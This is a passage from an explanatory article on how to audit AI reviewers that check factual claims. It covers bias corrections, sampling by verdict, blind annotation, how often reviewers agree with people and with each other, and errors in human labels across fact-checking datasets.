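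Lee and colleagues also gave a version of the correction for three or more labels and tested it in a simulation with six ratings, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The simulated reviewer overused the middle ratings. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 items when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265.

The developer knows from the corrected count that about 100 claims are contradicted, but not which of the 131 labels are wrong. A reviewer can also produce an accurate count despite many wrong labels if its errors cancel out. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a model to check whether recommended films, toys and businesses existed in a catalogue. On 201 items that a person had also labelled, the model wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 16. Despite these 24 errors, its estimate of the share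 of items in the catalogue was only 4 percentage points too low. Ravikumar chose the model for this small net error because the candidate methods had very similar F1 scores, but warns that a small net error doesn't make individual labels reliable.

### When the correction fails

The method still works if the mix of claims changes, for example if the next batch contains twice as many contradicted claims, provided the reviewer labels each kind of claim as it did in the audit. Lee and colleagues show that the method stays accurate when the mix changes, while several other correction methods become less accurate.

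A change in the error rates is more serious. Suppose the reviewer moves to a subject where it labels 4% of the claims that should be "verified" as "contradicted", instead of 2%. On the same mix of claims, it would report 163 as contradicted. Correcting this count with the old error rates would give 144, still far above 100, and the reviewer's output would not reveal the problem.

Comparisons between models are especially prone to error, because a reviewer may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large mark biology answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw marks placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95%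 interval that excluded zero. The reviewer's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, but 0.38 on Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler's results show that a low J makes the corrected rate unreliable, because the formula divides by J and so turns small errors in the estimated error rates into large errors in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a reviewer flagged no defects in one set of conversations with AI agents. No correction could recover the true number, because the reviewer's output would be the same whether it had missed every defect or there were none. If a reviewer with a recall of about 20% flags one conversation in ten, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending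 on the reviewer's exact recall and how often it raises false alarms.

Small audits cause similar trouble even with a good reviewer. Suppose the invented reviewer's audit includes 50 claims that should be labelled verified, and the reviewer labels one of them contradicted on average. If the sample happens to contain no such errors, the estimate of contradicted claims in the full batch becomes 143. With three errors it becomes 7, and with four it falls below zero. These figures assume that the audit gets all the other error rates right. Ravikumar had this problem with the film catalogue. The human sample included only three titles that weren't in the catalogue, and the corrected rates of nonexistent films came out negative for three of the four models.

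Confidence intervals should therefore reflect the uncertainty in both the audit and the batch. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this, and *AuAu* (2026) uses the bootstrap, which redraws the audit sample many times with replacement and repeats the correction each time. Labelling more claims by machine can't make up for a small audit. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7, the analyst needs about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited machine labels. For rare categories, they suggest merging labels or assuming some structure in the errors. Annotators' mistakes also distort the result, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, because the audit then measures agreement with the annotators rather than correctness.

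It may be simpler to estimate the share from the human labels alone, because a reviewer saves human labour only if it is accurate enough for the task. Lee and colleagues compared this simpler estimate with the corrected one, using the same number of human labels for both. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven reviewers they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise. On another test, AlpacaEval, a small commercial model was accurate enough.

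### Sampling by the reviewer's verdict

The scores and the corrections depend on a sound audit sample. Auditors often take equal numbers of claims that the reviewer labelled "verified", "unverified" and "contradicted", because a random sample of 100 claims from the invented reviewer, for example, would include only six or seven labelled "contradicted". This kind of sample measures precision properly, since precision concerns only the claims that received a given label.

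Sampling the same number of claims from each label distorts accuracy and recall. With 100 claims from each of the invented reviewer's labels, annotators would agree with about 76% of the sampled labels, although the reviewer labels 90.5% of all claims correctly. Its recall on contradicted claims would appear to be about 90% instead of 75%, because the sample includes most of the claims it called contradicted but only 100 of the 1,559 it called verified. The sample therefore misses nearly all of the ten contradicted claims that the reviewer labeled verified.

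Saeed and Razniewski chose the claims for their audit of the *LLMpedia* reviewer in this way, with 33 claims for each label in the Wikipedia sample. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) balanced their samples by one reviewer's verdicts, then used them to report how often three different reviewers agreed with people. The agreement rates on those samples may not hold for the full set of claims.

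Auditors can correct for this by weighting each claim by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks whether numbers in AI-written papers come from the underlying experiments, does this because its sample contains too many numbers that the checker had approved. For the invented reviewer, each sampled "verified" label would count as 15.6 claims and each "contradicted" label as 1.3. The weighting removes the bias from the estimate, but one or two labels can still change it a lot. If none of the 100 sampled claims labeled "verified" is actually contradicted, the estimated recall is about 83%. If one is, the estimate falls to 71%, and if two are, to 62%. Auditors who care about missed contradictions should therefore check many more of the claims that the reviewer verified.

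### Showing annotators the verdict

Annotators who see the reviewer's label before they decide tend to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, some with GPT-4's suggestions and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of people who had worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen them. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident.

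Choosing themes is subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues deliberately picked an ambiguous task. Experts may be better at resisting a wrong suggestion when they check a date against a document. But borderline claims in fact-checking also require judgement, and auditors most need an independent opinion on those claims.

Many auditors accept the risk of being swayed by the reviewer's label because agreeing or disagreeing is quicker than labelling from scratch. *RobustMAD* (2026) gave experts the reviewer's score and explanation and asked whether they agreed, on the grounds that blind scoring would be too laborious. The experts agreed 93.8% of the time, but this doesn't show what they would have decided without seeing the reviewer's answer. *DOCKET* (2026) also showed its annotator the labels, but states that the exercise was "not a blind re-annotation".

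*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how much an audit's design can matter. A reviewer had judged whether predicted research ideas matched later papers. The first audit used 80 idea–paper pairs. The reviewer had called half of these matches, compared with only about 1.7% of the full set. An expert labelled the pairs blind, then reconsidered any disagreements after reading the reviewer's reasons. The expert finally accepted 36 of the 40 matches, or 90%. Taken at face value, the sample would also suggest that the reviewer had found 36 of 42 true matches.

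A second audit used eight annotators who never saw the reviewer's verdicts, and weighted the results to reflect the full set. The resulting estimates were 46% for the reviewer's precision and 4% for its recall. The drop in precision from 90% may not be entirely due to the change in design, because the new annotators had only brief instructions and often disagreed with one another. The study still withdrew the 90% figure as an estimate of precision.

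Hiding the reviewer's verdict from annotators adds little work if they are labelling the claims anyway. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) also hid the reviewer's reasoning and the name of the model that had written each claim, and shuffled the claims so that annotators could infer nothing from their order. Auditors who want to learn from the reviewer's explanations can reveal them after the blind labelling. *RITE* (2026) locked each annotator's blind labels before showing the automatic ones, and used the blind labels as its main evidence.

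## How closely do reviewers agree with people and with one another?

In most human audits from 2025 and 2026, the AI reviewer and a person agreed on 75% to 95% of claims when both saw the same evidence and chose from two or three labels. Agreement was only 46% in a legal audit with four labels, and at most 34% in a test on peer reviews, where the human labels reflected evidence that the AI reviewer never saw. People usually confirmed "supported" labels more often than labels that rejected a claim, though some audits found no difference.

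### Early comparisons

In the original FActScore study, Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of the biographies. The two agreed on 96% of the statements from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from Perplexity AI. The best automatic version estimated the overall share of supported statements to within 2 percentage points of the human figure. It could still have mislabelled more than 2% of the statements, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share.

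Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* and compared its labels with those of the FActScore annotators. The labels matched on 72% of about 16,000 statements. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. Some of the disagreement may come from the evidence, since the annotators used Wikipedia while SAFE searched Google.

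OpenAI reported a similar result in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its reviewer searched the web for factual errors in the models' answers, and people who independently judged the same claims agreed with it on 75% of them. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the reviewer tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. In both cases the reviewer's developers decided who was right, so an outside check would be more convincing.

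### The recent audits

Newer audits cover a wider range of tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 clinical questions to 14 models and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline. A reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then decided how much of each claim the quotations supported. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) checked claims that human referees had made about machine-learning papers.

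The table compares these two audits with four others whose sampling or labels are described in earlier sections. The last column gives each label's precision, which is the share of the reviewer's uses of that label that people confirmed.

| Audit | Task | Labels | Sample and annotators | People with each other | People with the reviewer | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | Biographies and other long answers, against web search results | Supported, unsupported | 300 claims; two people, blind | 78% (kappa 0.50) | 84% (kappa 0.65) where the two people agreed | Supported 97%, unsupported 65% |
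| Saeed and Razniewski | AI-written encyclopedia articles, against Wikipedia | Supported, refuted, insufficient | 99 claims; one person, who saw the label | One annotator only | 88% | Supported 88%, refuted 82% as published, insufficient 94% |
| Qian and colleagues | Legal claims, against the passages cited for them | Supported, partial, unsupported, miscited | 148 claims; two people, blind | 89% (kappa 0.85) | 46% (kappa 0.28) where the two people agreed | Supported 69%, miscited 43% |
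| Zhang and colleagues | Clinical claims, against quotations | Fully supported, partially supported, neither | 70 claims; two people, blind | 91% (kappa 0.85) | 91% and 89% (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) | Fully 100% and 100%, partially 87% and 83%, neither 80% and 70% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | AI search answers, against the text of cited videos | Supported, or one of six kinds of unsupported | 102 and 101 claims; one person for each set | 88% on 49 shared claims | 90% and 95% for the best of three reviewers | Supported 100%, unsupported 90%, in the second set |
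| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Referees' claims, against the paper | Supported, partially supported, not supported, not determined | 300 claims; two people, independently | Kappa 0.96 | 34% at best with retrieved passages | – |

People can agree closely with one another on a task that an AI reviewer does badly. In the legal audit, the two annotators applied the four labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.85, but the reviewer's kappa with their shared labels was 0.28. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the annotators often disagreed. The reviewer, VeriScore, agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Its agreement rate of 84% covers only the easier claims, because it excludes the 22% on which the annotators disagreed.

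Some annotators also had ties to the projects. Two of the paper's authors did the labelling in both the factuality audit and the clinical audit, and the legal annotators were research collaborators. These annotators may be more likely than outsiders to interpret borderline labels as the designers do.

### Which labels people confirm

Human annotators nearly always agreed with VeriScore when it accepted a claim, but they overruled about a third of its rejections. They followed strict rules, which required the evidence to state or clearly imply every part of a claim, including names, dates and numbers. In the overruled cases, VeriScore had therefore missed support that a careful reader could find in the search results. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the factual precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, too low.

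The clinical reviewer was also too strict when it erred. Both annotators confirmed all 30 of its "fully supported" labels. They disagreed with the reviewer 14 times in total, and each time the annotator thought the quotation supported more of the claim than the reviewer did. Thirteen of these disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as full and partial support.

The choice between those labels can be close when the quotation lacks a detail in the claim. One answer said that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week, so it only partly supported the claim. Two careful readers may choose different labels when a detail follows only indirectly from the quotation or barely matters to the claim.

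Gemini 3 Flash was also too strict, though less so, in the audit of AI search answers. It flagged all 46 claims that the second annotator considered unsupported, but also five that the annotator accepted. Reviewers are often too strict, but not always. On the same claims, Grok 4.1 Fast was more often too lenient than too strict, missing seven unsupported claims and flagging three that the annotator accepted.

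The direction of error can also change with the evidence. Amatya and colleagues had the same annotators judge some of the biography claims against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results. On the claims where the annotators agreed with one another, they confirmed 76% of the reviewer's "supported" labels and 78% of its "unsupported" ones, without the large gap found with web results.

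When a scheme separates contradicted claims from unverified ones, agreement can be lowest on "contradicted", as it was in the *LLMpedia* audit by Saeed and Razniewski. The disputes were usually over whether the evidence contradicted the claim or did not address it. The paper reports 82% agreement on "refuted", its label for contradicted claims, but this is probably too high. It would mean that the annotator confirmed 27 of the 33 "refuted" labels, yet the paper also reports that the annotator chose "refuted" for only 24 claims in total. The annotator can therefore have confirmed at most 24 of the 33, or 73%.

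In a second *LLMpedia* sample, which used evidence from selected websites, the annotator confirmed seven of ten "refuted" labels and nine of ten "insufficient" ones. The published figure for "supported" is 93.3%, which is impossible with the stated ten claims. The annotator confirmed "refuted" labels least often in both samples, but the samples are so small that a few changed labels would alter the comparison.

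Saeed and Razniewski argue that the errors matter little to their main results because they largely cancel. In the Wikipedia sample, the reviewer called 33 claims supported and the annotator called 37 supported. However, the sample contained equal numbers of each label, so the errors need not cancel across all claims, of which the reviewer called 68.4% supported and only 1.2% refuted. If 12% of the "supported" labels are wrong, as in the sample, correcting them removes about 8 percentage points from the supported share. Correcting errors in the other two labels could add back only about 2. The corrected share would be between 60% and 62%, but this estimate is very uncertain because the 12% comes from four errors in 33 labels.

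### Why more labels bring more disagreement

Two raters have more ways to disagree when there are more labels to choose from. If one chooses "partial" and the other "unsupported", they agree only after those two labels are merged. Raters who chose the same label still agree after the merger. Merging labels can therefore raise the percentage of agreement or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

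In the legal audit, Qian and colleagues found that GANDR matched the annotators' shared label on only 46% of 131 claims when it used all four of its labels. It did especially badly with "miscited", a label that people confirmed in only 15 of 35 cases. When the researchers merged "partial", "unsupported" and "miscited" into a single warning that a claim needs attention, precision was 0.80 and recall 0.88. Those figures imply that agreement rose to 77%, or 101 of the 131 claims.

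Even so, the merged score makes the reviewer look better than it is. The same figures imply that 88 of the 131 claims deserved a warning, so a program that flagged every claim without reading it would have had an F1 of 0.80, not far below the reviewer's 0.84. The reviewer's missed warnings are more worrying for a lawyer, since 11 of the 35 claims it called supported deserved one. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the reviewer's labels, so these totals don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

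Fine labels are also hard to apply when one claim fits several of them. Suppose a video says that a treatment helps some patients, and an AI search answer says that it helps 40% of patients. A reviewer could call the answer "overstated", because it is more definite than the video, or "unverifiable", because the video gives no percentage. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found that reviewers split in this way. GPT-5.2 labelled 60% to 66% of the claims it flagged as "overstated", depending on the subject. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labelled 58% to 82% of theirs as "unverifiable".

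Reporting agreement on both the full and merged label schemes lets readers judge which errors matter to them. For example, a wrong "miscited" label leads a lawyer to look for a different rule, while confusing "partial" with "unsupported" may make little difference.

### When people and reviewers see different evidence

*Peerify* reports two results that seem to conflict. Its automatic labels match the human labels on 90.3% of the 300 audited claims, with a kappa of 0.87. But when Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave five models passages from the papers and asked them to label the same claims, no model matched the human labels on more than 34.0% of them with any of the four search methods used to find the passages. Labeling every claim "partially supported" would have matched 36%.

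The two results come from different kinds of evidence. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the automatic labels by reading the discussion between the referees and the paper's authors, and judging from the authors' replies whether each claim was right. A person settled cases where the two models disagreed. The five models in the test saw only passages from the paper.

Suppose a referee complains that the authors never tried their method on noisy data, and the authors admit this in their reply. The discussion then supports the referee's claim. But if the paper doesn't mention noise, a model that reads only the paper could reasonably answer "not determined".

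Most of the labels changed when the same two models judged all 800 claims in the collection again, using the papers without the discussions. A person again settled the models' disagreements. The new set has 359 claims labelled "not determined", compared with 84 in the set made with the discussions. The two sets matched on 175 claims, or 22%. Chance alone would produce a match on about 20%, given how often each set used each label.

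The 90.3% therefore measures how well models and people read an argument between authors and referees, not how well a model can check a referee's claim against a paper. The five tested models did much better when the answer was in the paper. Some claims were taken directly from the papers, so all of them were supported, and the best set-up accepted 90.4% of these.

Differences in evidence don't explain all of the difficulty, though. On the 175 claims whose label was the same with either kind of evidence, the best model using retrieved passages was right only 51.4% of the time. Referees' claims often mix fact with judgement, and the evidence needed to check one may be in an appendix or spread over several sections.

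The same reviewer can label a claim differently when given different evidence. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's verifier twice on the same biography claims, once with web search results and once with the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model's biographies, the two labels matched on 73% of claims. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Both labels could be right even when they differed, because a fact may appear on a local news site but not in an encyclopedia.

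Biomedical claims show the same dependence on evidence. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested models on 1,752 claims from five collections of medical and public-health statements, each with a reference label of supported, contradicted or unaddressed. They ran three language models that returned only a label, and averaged their macro-F1 scores:

| What the models received | Mean macro-F1 |
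|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.33 |
| The claim and abstracts retrieved from PubMed | 0.34 |
| The claim and the reference evidence | 0.65 |

PubMed is a database of medical research, so its abstracts are authoritative, but they often didn't address the claim being checked. Many of the claims came from news and public-health reporting, and a research abstract may be the wrong kind of source for checking those. Once the models had the evidence behind the reference labels, their own labels came much closer to the reference labels.

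Medicine thus appears among both the best and the worst results. A reviewer agreed closely with people when it compared a clinical claim with a short quotation, but poorly with reference labels when it had to work from abstracts found by a search. The subject seems to matter less than whether the reviewer has the relevant evidence in front of it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found only modest differences between subjects when the task stayed the same. All three of their reviewers agreed on 91% of economic claims, 89% of medical claims and 85% of general ones. The legal audit doesn't establish that law is unusually hard, because it also used the most demanding labels.

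### How far reviewers agree with one another

When reviewers flag few claims, they can agree on nearly every claim and still disagree about many of the flagged ones. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 check 11,943 claims against the videos that an AI search system had cited. Gemini and Grok agreed on more than 96% of claims. But Gemini flagged only 3.8% of medical claims and Grok 3.7%, so they would have agreed on 93% of those claims even if each had flagged that many at random.

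The third reviewer, GPT-5.2, was much stricter. It flagged 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, while the other two flagged 3.7% to 6.5%. Someone who saw only GPT-5.2's results would think the search system two or three times less reliable. The human labels don't clearly show whether GPT-5.2 was too strict. The first annotator accepted 12 claims that it had flagged, which suggests it was, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the second annotator on 94.1% of claims.

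These percentages aren't directly comparable with the agreement between reviewers, because the researchers balanced the human samples by Gemini's verdicts. Agreement is harder to reach on a sample with so many doubtful claims, so 94% agreement there is a stronger result than 96% on the full collection.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 repeat the work of their clinical reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on all 7,049 claims that came with an accurate quotation. DeepSeek had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-5-mini but only 0.65 with Grok. DeepSeek labeled 55% of the claims fully supported, GPT-5-mini 53% and Grok 43%. The human audit covered only DeepSeek's labels, so we can't infer much about Grok's from the audit's good result.

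Strictness does not appear to be a fixed trait of a company's models. One Grok model was the strictest of the three clinical reviewers. Another was one of the two lenient reviewers in the video study, where it made more errors by missing unsupported claims than by wrongly flagging supported ones. The studies used different model versions, instructions and evidence, any of which could explain the difference. A developer who replaces a reviewer or moves it to a new task therefore needs a new human audit.

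The choice of reviewer may affect models' scores more than their ranking. All three clinical reviewers ranked GPT-5-mini first and Kimi K3 last by the share of quoted claims with full support. The gaps between models varied more across reviewers. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by 36 percentage points in DeepSeek's review and by 24 in Grok's.

Amatya and colleagues found something similar when they replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b to mark short answers against a reference answer. The switch changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The untrained model's measured accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but the same two training methods did worst under both markers. Smaller differences between methods were less reliable, and the method that ranked first under GPT-4o fell to second under gpt-oss-120b.

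## How reliable are the human labels?

Most audits treat the human label as correct, so every disagreement counts against the reviewer, even when the label is wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe a case from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported, so a reviewer that rejected it was marked wrong. The study behind the label found no convincing link between breast cancer and common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but it didn't rule out a link with a rare mutation, which other research treats as a risk factor.

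Even a small share of wrong human labels can make a good reviewer look less accurate than it is. Suppose there are two possible labels, a reviewer labels a fraction *a* of claims correctly, and a fraction *e* of the human labels is wrong at random. The reviewer agrees with the human labels on a fraction *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* of claims, where the second term covers claims that both get wrong. If 6.7% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 93.3% and one that is right 95% of the time scores 89%. Real errors are rarely random, though. If the same wording misleads both people and reviewers, the measured score may be too high.

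### Rereading the disputed labels

The 6.7% figure comes from Seo and colleagues, who looked for wrong labels in 14 existing collections of statements paired with documents. They first used a language model to discard statements too vague to check and a text-matching program to discard those copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 examples, about half labelled "attributable" to the document and half "not attributable".

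To avoid rereading all the examples, Seo and colleagues had four models label each one and explain their answers. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the examples. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then checked whether the disagreeing model's explanation covered the whole statement, matched that model's label and was logically sound at each step. Only 344 examples passed all three checks and went to human readers.

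Two of the paper's authors read each of these examples and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When neither saw anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both accepted the reasoning, and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They agreed on only 52.4% of examples at first, so they went over many of the disagreements again to remove careless mistakes. Their final count was 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous examples.

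Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four main kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Statement | What the document offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer. | A profile of a fashion photographer called Richardson, with no first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet. | A spokesperson's remark that the tweet was a joke and meant no offence |
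| Knowledge | 20.1% | The Araona language has the Spanish ñ. | A table of sounds with the phonetic symbol for ñ, which the reader has to recognise |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs around 198 pounds. | An average of 197.9 pounds |

Careful readers could disagree about the first three examples. The fourth hardly seems ambiguous, since "around 198" plainly covers 197.9, and other readers might have counted the original label as a mistake. So whether an example counts as mislabeled or ambiguous also depends on who is judging.

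The count of wrong labels could be too low, because nobody reread the other 1,405 examples. If all four models repeated a human mistake, the wrong label stayed in the collection. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, though their preliminary checks suggested that such cases were few. They also warn that the share of wrong or ambiguous examples, about 16%, doesn't apply to the original collections, because they had filtered and rebalanced them.

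The count could also be too high. The annotators judged a model's argument, which had already passed three checks, instead of labelling the example from scratch. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully. They rejected 68 of the arguments, so they weren't accepting everything they read. But without a blind comparison, it is unclear how many of the 117 labels they would have changed on their own.

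Some of the "wrong" labels may reflect a stricter standard. The four models were told to accept a statement if the document strongly implied it, whereas the human labels came from 14 projects with their own rules. Based on the published totals, more than half of the 117 corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable". An annotator who had been told to require explicit support could have been right to label a strongly implied statement "not attributable".

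### What cleaner labels changed

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples in a set called GRAYFACTS and the rest, with corrected labels, in CLEARFACTS. This changed the ranking of the reviewers. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, came second of nine on the original labels, with a macro-F1 of 73.4 out of 100. On CLEARFACTS it scored 81.2 and came fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and from third place to second.

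Bad labels probably distorted the original ranking, and the method used to find them may have distorted the new one too. Seo and colleagues corrected or removed a label only if a general-purpose language model had disagreed with it, which tends to favour other models that make similar judgements. They left the four models used in the search out of the ranking, but o1 may still have many of the same tendencies as o3-mini, one of the four.

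The same selection helps explain why some models scored far below random guessing on GRAYFACTS, where o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Every example was in the set because a model had disagreed with its original label, and these scores used the original labels. The agreement between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more informative than these scores. It was 85.3% on CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% on GRAYFACTS.

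Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models. The best, o1, rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on CLEARFACTS. Four other sets of examples gave similar results for the models they tried. However, the new prompt also had a stricter rule that any missing information made a statement "not attributable", so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. On the contextually ambiguous statements, o1 answered "attributable" 87% of the time with the original prompt and 60% with the new one. The documents were the same, so changing the prompt was enough to change many of the borderline labels.

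The cleaner set also showed that MiniCheck did well on simpler examples but fell behind on those that required combining several facts. Seo and colleagues trained another small model, with 8 billion parameters, on a standard collection of sentence pairs, then added 25,200 artificial examples that required several steps of reasoning. The added examples raised its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8. On CoverBench, a collection of complex claims that includes questions about tables, its score rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

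Other researchers have found many doubtful labels by rereading disagreements. *MERMAID* (2026) reports on 166 cases in which a reviewer built on GPT-4o disagreed with the labels in three fact-checking collections. Its developers upheld the original label in only about a third of these cases. Many of the other claims lacked a date or place, or had several parts that a single label couldn't describe. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of the conversational turns they examined. A few of those turns had been labeled "unverifiable" only because the original annotators judged them without the earlier conversation.

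### When experts revise their labels

Greater expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Huang and colleagues had PhD students write research questions on subjects in which the students had published. AI research tools answered with long reports, and the students checked about 40 sentences from each. The students knew that the sentences included hidden tests, which they had to pass to receive full pay.

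The test collection contained 143 of these control claims. The researchers made 120 of them by adding an error to a real sentence. One change swapped the findings of two cited studies, and another turned "one in 1,000" bacterial cells into "one in 300". The other 23 were narrow claims that their sources supported. The students later saw how the researchers had made the control claims, and confirmed 99.3% of the intended answers.

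Working alone, the students labelled 60.8% of the control claims correctly. Their error rate on ordinary claims could differ from 39%, because 84% of the control claims were unsupported, compared with 27% of the other claims. Someone who rejected every control claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students made 56 mistakes and only 23 control claims were supported, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

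The students then revised their labels in three rounds, each with a stronger AI reviewer. When the reviewer disagreed with a label, the student read its verdict and evidence and decided whether to change the label. The researchers told the students that both the students' labels and the reviewer's verdicts could be wrong, but not how good the reviewer was. Accuracy on the control claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

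The students could have improved just by deferring to a better judge. The paper's breakdown, whose totals match the first of these rounds, suggests that they did more than that. It gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of claims:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right at first | 64: all stayed right | 23: 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Student wrong at first | 40: 32 became right, 8 stayed wrong | 16: all stayed wrong |

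The reviewer was right on 104 of the 143 claims, so always deferring to it would have given students a score of 72.7%, below the 80.4% they actually reached. Students changed 80% of their wrong labels when the reviewer was right, but only 17% of their right labels when it was wrong. Most of the gain in this round therefore seems to come from students correcting mistakes, not from simply deferring to the reviewer.

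It is harder to tell for the later rounds, because deferring to a more accurate reviewer would also produce more accurate labels. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The three rounds of revision took about half as much time as the original labelling, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without a reviewer's help. The method also can't correct a mistake that the student and the reviewer share, as the 16 claims in the last cell show. Seo and colleagues' search for wrong labels has the same limitation.

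Huang and colleagues also used their reviewer to question older collections. Its labels differed from SciFact's on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these cases, the abstract supplied with the claim didn't justify SciFact's label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, preferring SciFact's explanation in six and the reviewer's in four. Huang and colleagues estimate that the reviewer's real accuracy was 94.7%, not the measured 84.6%. But this estimate counts all 12 poorly justified labels in the reviewer's favour, although some of those labels could be right despite the inadequate evidence.

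The result for ExpertQA, a collection of answers to specialists' questions, is more convincing. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the original label or the reviewer's answer, and agreed with the reviewer on 28. But they were allowed to use AI tools, so they may have picked up some of the reviewer's mistakes.

### How far annotators agree with one another

Fact-checking collections usually report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two annotators. Several apply FEVER's design to other languages, including *CFEVER* (2024) in Chinese and *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) in Czech. *ViFactCheck* (2024) covers Vietnamese news. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) took questions that people had typed into a search engine, rewrote them as claims, and had annotators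 compare the claims with sections of Wikipedia articles.

| Collection | Sample checked for agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *ViFactCheck* | 726 claims, three annotators | 0.83 |
| *CFEVER* | 1,936 claims, five annotators | 0.79 |
| FEVER (Thorne and colleagues) | 7,506 claims, five annotators | 0.68 |
| CTKFacts, in *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* | 7.5% of claims, four labels each | 0.63 |
| AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | 100 claims, labelled again by a second group | 0.50 |
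| Search questions (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues) | Claims paired with Wikipedia sections | 0.36 |

Agreement was lowest on the two collections whose claims came from outside the project. The search questions were often unclear about place or time. For example, "the legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, and a Wikipedia article may discuss both. Agreement on the search questions rose to 0.52 when annotators read only an article's introduction.

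Schlichtkrull and colleagues give a higher headline figure for AVeriTeC, 0.619, using a different kappa that assumes annotators choosing among four labels would agree a quarter of the time by chance. This implies that the annotators agreed on about 71.4% of the claims, since (0.714 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) is about 0.619. The researchers chose this measure because most of their claims are refuted, which lowers Fleiss' kappa. Either choice is defensible, but 0.619 shouldn't be compared directly with FEVER's 0.68. The sample also left out some of the hardest cases, because the project had discarded claims on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt.

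Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia for FEVER evidence without a suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found only 72% of the sentences that the experts found. Several annotators could therefore miss the same sentence and agree on "not enough info". *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that FEVER records no evidence for these claims, which makes such a mistake hard to trace. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found 91.2% correctly annotated.

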